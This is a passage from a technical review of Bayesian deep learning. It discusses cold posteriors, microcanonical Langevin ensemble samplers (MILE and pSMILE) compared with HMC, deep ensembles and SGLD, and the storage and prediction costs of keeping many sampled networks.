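These causes are not mutually exclusive. *Disentangling the Roles of Curation, Data-Augmentation and the Prior* (2021) reproduced the effect with each of the three alone. *On Cold Posteriors of Probabilistic Neural Networks* identifies underfitting as their common factor and proves that cooling cannot help unless the posterior at $T = 1$ underfits. A wrong prior or likelihood that causes overfitting therefore does not produce the effect.

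### If the exact posterior predicts badly

Wenzel and colleagues asked what use more accurate approximations would be if the exact posterior were poor. This matters for the trade-off because the third premise is only that a restricted family changes the predictions, not that it makes them worse.

Izmailov and colleagues found that methods closer to HMC were generally more accurate on ordinary test images, so a richer posterior was useful there. This pattern did not hold on corrupted images, where mean-field inference was 4.5 points more accurate than HMC despite being the furthest from it of all the averaging methods. Someone who expects corrupted inputs therefore has little reason to accept a smaller model to get a more faithful posterior, at least under the usual Gaussian prior.

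Improving the model can also matter more than improving the inference. On CIFAR-10, Wenzel and colleagues' ordinary ResNet-20 reached 92.2 per cent accuracy with data augmentation, while HMC reached 89.6 per cent without it. The comparison is rough because the networks differed in some details and HMC had fewer training images. Still, 60 million epochs of sampling did not make up for the missing augmentation. Nobody has yet combined augmentation with full HMC in a way that gives a clear likelihood.

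### Microcanonical Langevin ensembles

Newer samplers need far less computation than HMC because they start from weights found by ordinary training. *Microcanonical Langevin Ensembles* (Sommer, Nozadze and colleagues, 2025) combines a deep ensemble with a sampler in which a particle moves at constant speed and the gradient changes only its direction. The method, MILE, has no accept-or-reject step and instead tunes the step size to keep the energy error small.

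  1. Train several networks, usually about ten, from different random starts.
  2. Start a chain at each trained network and run 50,000 steps to let it settle and to tune the sampler.
  3. Run 10,000 more steps and keep every tenth or hundredth set of weights.
  4. Average the predictions over the samples from all the chains.

Every step needs two gradients, so a chain takes 120,000 full passes through the data, compared with about 20 million for one of Izmailov and colleagues' HMC chains.

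The table shows results for regression networks with two hidden layers of 16 units. The HMC-based method also starts from the ensemble but uses NUTS, a version of HMC that sets trajectory lengths automatically. The sampling times exclude the ensemble's training time.

| | Airfoil noise | Bicycle hire | Protein structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test log-likelihood, ensemble | 0.024 | 0.390 | −1.024 |
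| Test log-likelihood, NUTS | 0.558 | 0.625 | −0.760 |
| Test log-likelihood, MILE | 0.612 | 0.645 | −0.750 |
| Minutes to train the ensemble | 0.6 | 5.7 | 12.4 |
| Extra minutes, NUTS | 2.3 | 48.3 | 152.9 |
| Extra minutes, MILE | 0.8 | 5.4 | 19.5 |

MILE took about as long as training the ensemble, and the samples around each mode clearly improved the regression likelihoods. The gains in classification were smaller. On Fashion-MNIST, a network with 61,706 weights reached 91.8 per cent accuracy with the ensemble and 92.5 per cent with MILE. The largest sampled network had 106,190 weights, and sampling time grew with the square of the number of training examples.

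Averaging more networks does not fully explain the gain. *On the Interplay of Priors and Overparametrization in Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors* (Kobialka, Kolb and colleagues, 2026) compared 1,000 chains with an ensemble of 1,000 networks. The chains had a lower error on the bicycle data (0.226 against 0.251) and almost the same accuracy on Fashion-MNIST (87.2 against 87.1 per cent). Most of the benefit of adding chains came from the first few.

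Kobialka and colleagues also suggest why large networks may be easier to sample than small ones. Suppose the data fix the slope of a linear network with $M$ hidden units at $\beta$. As $M$ grows, each weight's posterior variance approaches its prior variance, and the covariance between a unit's incoming and outgoing weights shrinks as $\beta/M$. Plots of pairs of weights therefore change from separate, sharply curved ridges to one smooth cloud. The small covariances still determine the slope, as in the wide networks on which mean-field inference failed, and a sampler preserves them because it moves all the weights together.

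### From full data to small batches again

To reach larger networks, Sommer, Diao and colleagues (2026), in *Can Microcanonical Langevin Dynamics Leverage Mini-Batch Gradient Noise?*, replaced MILE's full gradients with small-batch estimates. The noise in these estimates replaces the noise that the original sampler adds. They proved that this noise biases the samples because it is stronger for some weights than for others, so they rescaled each weight by its estimated noise. They also undid any step with an unusually large energy error. Without that safeguard, the sampler failed on large networks.

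They compared the resulting method, pSMILE, with ensembles and two older stochastic-gradient samplers. The tests used a ResNet-18 with 11.2 million weights on CIFAR-10 and a vision transformer with 22 million weights on a ten-class subset of ImageNet.

| Method | ResNet-18 accuracy | ResNet-18 log-likelihood | Transformer accuracy | Transformer log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble | 90.0% | −0.303 | 76.9% | −0.986 |
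| SGLD with cycles | 91.4% | −0.258 | 76.4% | −0.782 |
| Sampling with momentum | 91.0% | −0.291 | 75.8% | −0.784 |
| pSMILE | 91.4% | −0.260 | 77.3% | −0.771 |

All three samplers had better likelihoods than the ensemble, but pSMILE did no better than cyclical SGLD on the ResNet-18 and only slightly better on the transformer. Its clearer advantage is that it tolerates a badly chosen step size. On a small language model with 10.8 million weights, it improved on the ensemble at every step size over a range of four orders of magnitude, while sampling with momentum failed at some. Sommer and colleagues acknowledge that the rescaling is approximate and leaves some bias.

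In *Position*, Sommer and Rügamer (2026) argue from such results that researchers should now focus on sampling rather than better variational families. They report that pSMILE also beat variational inference and Laplace's method on the ResNet-18. On the airfoil data, one chain of 1,000 samples matched an ensemble of 35 networks, which took longer to train. Mean-field inference did worse than sampling there. Sommer and Rügamer both helped to develop MILE and pSMILE.

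The largest examples they collect are less decisive. On an image network with 73 million weights, sampling achieved a negative log-likelihood of 0.31, compared with 0.56 for a single network made by averaging SGD's weights, but it was not compared with an ensemble. Another team sampled 218 million of the 8 billion weights in the Llama 3 language model. The model's score for detecting unfamiliar text rose from 0.80 to 0.95, but its loss on English text worsened from 4.20 to 4.40.

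### Storage and prediction

These results are consistent with the first premise, that nobody can compute the exact weight posterior of a deep network. Sommer and Rügamer concede that sampling remains an approximation and that no one can guarantee convergence with a realistic amount of computation. In addition, most of the comparisons measure test performance, which cannot show how close the samples are to the posterior.

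Faster sampling does weaken the argument from that premise for using a restricted family. For networks of up to tens of millions of weights, a practitioner can now keep correlations and several modes with little more training compute than an ensemble needs. The fourth premise, that flexible posteriors are too computationally demanding for large networks, therefore depends less on training than it once did.

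Much of the computation and memory that sampling requires goes to prediction and storage. Sommer and Rügamer estimate that predictions from recent sampled networks can take up to 1,000 times as much computation as those from an ordinary network. Mean-field inference also needs a forward pass for every draw, but it can generate draws from two stored numbers per weight, whereas a sampler has to store every network it will use. A thousand sampled networks therefore take 500 times as much memory as a mean-field Gaussian. For the GPT-2 model with 773 million weights that Shen and colleagues trained with IVON, that would be 3.1 terabytes instead of 6.2 gigabytes.

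Keeping fewer samples reduces both storage and the computation needed for prediction, and Sommer and Rügamer propose research on compressing a large set of samples into a small, informative one. For very large models, they also suggest sampling only adapters or other subsets of the weights, which again raises the problem of treating the remaining weights as known. Until compression works well, practitioners still have to choose between a larger model and a richer posterior. A thousand samples of the ResNet-18 take up 45 gigabytes, enough to store one network with 11 billion weights.
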